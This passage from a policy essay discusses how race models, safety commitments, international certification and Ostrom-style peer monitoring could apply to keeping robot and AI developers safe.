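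Newer work in this line adds other players. *Trust or Check?* (2026) studies how users' trust in AI systems evolves, and *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) looks at the press. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, still lists as an open question how scandals and widely reported failures change developers' incentives. It also argues that many of the worst AI risks may fall first on developers and immediate users. This is partly true of robots, because the owner is often the person nearest the machine.

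### Commitments that carry a penalty

A regulator often can't tell which zone a new technology is in. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, show that punishing every unsafe developer then suppresses useful risk-taking when the danger is low. They propose punishing only those who promised to be safe and broke the promise. Before a race, two developers can agree to act safely, and the agreement counts only if both accept. This leaves five strategies:

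- Agree, act safely and punish a partner who cheats.
- Agree and act safely, but never punish.
- Agree and cheat.
- Refuse to agree and act unsafely.
- Refuse to agree but act safely anyway.

Punishment slows the cheat's development. A developer that punishes a partner also loses some speed itself, unless an outside institution does the punishing.

At low risk, most developers refuse to agree and act unsafely, which is the best outcome by the model's measure. At intermediate risk, those who agree and punish take over. At high risk, developers act safely without needing an agreement. An outside institution produces similar results. However, if punishing slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

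The pledge against arming robots had the promise without the penalty, which left room for companies to agree and cheat.

In the main version of the model, developers willing to commit to safety act unsafely when a rival refuses, so refusing brings no easy advantage. That threat would also be unacceptable for robots. Boston Dynamics, for example, can hardly threaten to arm its robots until Ghost Robotics signs an agreement. However, Han and colleagues report similar safety outcomes from a variant in which such developers stay safe without an agreement, so the result may not depend entirely on the threat.

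A commitment can also help when a firm makes it alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm credibly commits to going slower. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that firms may support regulation because common constraints ease the pressure to keep pace. This would give Boston Dynamics a business reason to support the Massachusetts bill, in addition to its views on armed robots.

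### How 338 people played the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested a similar game on people recruited online. Each participant played a company racing one rival. In every round, they chose either safe development, which moved them one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. From the sixth round on, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development risked losing everything. The risk grew with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

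The data supported none of the study's main predictions, which had been registered in advance. People facing a maximum risk of 90 percent did not behave significantly more safely than those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of participants' willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

A later, exploratory analysis found that participants tended to follow their rivals. When the two were level and a participant had just played safe, the odds of that participant making an unsafe choice were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe as if the rival had played safe. The effect in the paper's title is less certain. When both had just played safe, participants who were further ahead were less likely to make an unsafe choice, but this was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113).

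These results are exploratory and need repeating. The experiment also never varied how competitive the race was, so it can't show that competition caused the unsafe play, and players who took risks endangered only themselves. Still, the finding that people copy a rival's last move fits Han's assumption that conduct depends on what others do, and suggests that a visible violation can encourage more. A regulator that announces that a third of builders lack a required part may therefore do harm unless it also announces what happened to those builders.

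### Certifying countries instead of companies

In all of these models, somebody has to detect and punish cheating, which is difficult when the builders live in different countries. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organization that would certify countries that adopt minimum safety standards and show that their own regulators can enforce them. Members would ban imports of products that contain AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips and other inputs.

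A country whose robot makers earned $150 million a year in certified markets would have a good reason to spend $20 million a year on the inspectors needed for certification. Certifying the whole country, rather than each firm separately, also makes exporters depend on the conduct of firms that sell only at home, because exporters could lose their foreign sales if domestic enforcement is weak.

Trade bans are also hard to enforce, because each importing country would like to keep buying cheap robots while others enforce the ban. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only countries that enforce it. If enforcing the ban cost our imaginary country $30 million a year in forgone cheap imports, dropping the ban would save that money, but the country would lose its certificate and its exporters would lose $150 million. The arrangement could fail if a few large markets left, because losing a certificate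 would then cost the remaining countries less.

The proposal borrows from systems that already exist:

| Industry | Who assesses countries | What a failing country risks |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO; the American FAA also makes its own assessments | The FAA can stop its airlines from flying to the United States |
| Shipping | The UN's maritime agency, IMO | Foreign ports can detain its ships or turn them away |
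| Finance | The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering | A place on a public grey or black list |

Trager and colleagues report that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, to 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Aircraft and navigation also improved enormously, so ICAO deserves only part of the credit. The share of countries complying with the money-laundering rules rose from 36 percent in 2012 to 76 percent in 2022, but countries can comply without reducing money laundering, which is hard to measure. Better evidence comes from Hoffman and colleagues, cited by Trager's group, who found that treaties with a trade component were much more likely to achieve their aims.

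The certification scheme suits robots better than AI models, because a customs officer can stop a robot, while Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods. The American listing of foreign-made robots is already a strong trade barrier, but a country cannot gain access to the market by enforcing safety rules well, as it could under certification.

The proposed trade ban cannot affect someone who neither imports nor exports. A hobbyist in an uncertified country who downloads a design, prints the frame and buys motors from a local factory loses nothing when other countries ban imports from there. Export controls would help only if a part had to come from abroad, and China makes nearly all the parts of a humanoid. In a certified country, the hobbyist would be subject to national law, but enforcement would again depend on the local inspector. The proposal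 also covers only civilian AI, so it would not stop an army from arming robot dogs.

### Robot makers that share a market

Armstrong's race has one winner, and whether the one possible disaster happens depends only on the winner's safety. Robot makers sell alongside one another for years, and when one maker's robot injures someone, the other makers' robots keep working. The number of accidents therefore depends on the safety of all the robots in use. Five companies with 2,000 robots each would cause as many accidents as two companies with 5,000 each if the accident rate per robot were the same. Having more companies increases accidents only indirectly, for example if price competition leads them to cut safety budgets or if inspectors can't visit them all.

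The result on enmity applies better to a shared market. A company that loses a sale there can try again next month, so losing matters less to it than to a team competing for a single prize. In the version of Armstrong's model where no team knows its own or others' capability, with five teams and µ = 2, cutting enmity from 1 to 0.5 reduces the risk from 60 to 20 percent. A contract for one supplier to provide all of a country's hospital robots would raise enmity again, but the buyer could avoid that by splitting the order.

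The advice to keep capabilities secret does not carry over to robots. Buyers and inspectors need to compare robots, and builders who interact repeatedly can respond to what they learn, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The model's condition for restraint, a shared disaster, can be met even without a literal catastrophe if builders believe that one child's death would lead a government to ban every household humanoid. But that belief restrains only builders who expect to still be in business when the ban comes.

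A second version of Han's model is closer to the robot market. In it, the race is so long that the final prize hardly matters, and developers depend on their income from each round. An inspector catches an unsafe developer with some probability, and the developer then earns nothing in that round, much like a company whose product a shop has stopped selling. In the paper's example, two developers share a market worth 4 per round, and safety costs 1. Its payoffs for developers who are always safe or always unsafe imply that safe conduct spreads once inspectors catch an unsafe developer about 49 percent of the time, even if skipping safety never causes a setback. If skipping safety carries a 40 percent risk of a setback, catching unsafe developers about 25 percent of the time is enough.

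Shops that demand a certificate could reach such rates for commercial robots, but no inspector will reach them for home-built ones. Robot law should also not adopt Han and colleagues' advice for long races. They recommend encouraging risk-taking in some cases where developers take more precautions than their own earnings justify, but again the calculation leaves out harm to people outside the race.

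Robot makers also learn from each other's accidents. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay a launch so that a rival discovers the problems first, but that a race to launch too early becomes more likely as firms' technologies become more alike. This is a concern for robotics because robot makers increasingly build on the same few AI models and reference designs.

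The exception is deliberate weakest-link harm, where the number of builders matters as much as it does in Armstrong's race.

### Monitoring by other builders

Most of these proposals rely on an authority above the builders. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent decades studying fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users made and enforced their own rules. Her 2009 Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States*, reports that people in laboratory games took less from a shared resource once they could talk to each other, although standard theory predicted that talking would change nothing. Large studies of irrigation in Nepal and of forests around the world also contradicted the belief that governments always manage such resources better than their users.

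Ostrom looked for features that long-lived arrangements had in common. According to *Design principles derived from studies of long-enduring institutions for governing sustainable resources*, most people affected by the rules can help to change them, and the monitors are users or answer at least partly to them. Penalties are graduated according to the seriousness and circumstances of the violation. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* adds that people are more likely to break rules imposed from outside, and that insiders monitor and enforce rules better than outsiders.

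Insiders have two advantages: they are often already present when someone breaks a rule, and they know which violations matter. A farmer waiting for a turn at the irrigation channel, for example, can see whether the neighbour has closed the gate. A small first penalty is easier to impose on a neighbour than a ruinous one, and it reminds people who broke a rule by mistake that somebody is watching.

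Builders of open robots could work the same way. A group that shares a humanoid design could first privately message a member whose published version lacks the power cut-off. If nothing changed, the group could put a warning on that version, then remove it from the shared collection, then stop helping with repairs and report dangerous cases to the authorities. sunnypilot already bans developers who weaken driver monitoring, which resembles the later steps.

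The comparison with Ostrom's irrigators has limits. A farmer can't easily leave the valley, but a builder can quickly join another forum under a new name. The irrigators also suffered when their own system failed, while a robot club's members may never meet the person their robot injures. The members therefore have less reason to be strict, and the club would need outsiders among those who write its rules. Graduated penalties also don't suit a builder who is mounting a gun on a robot, because a friendly first warning gives that person time to finish.
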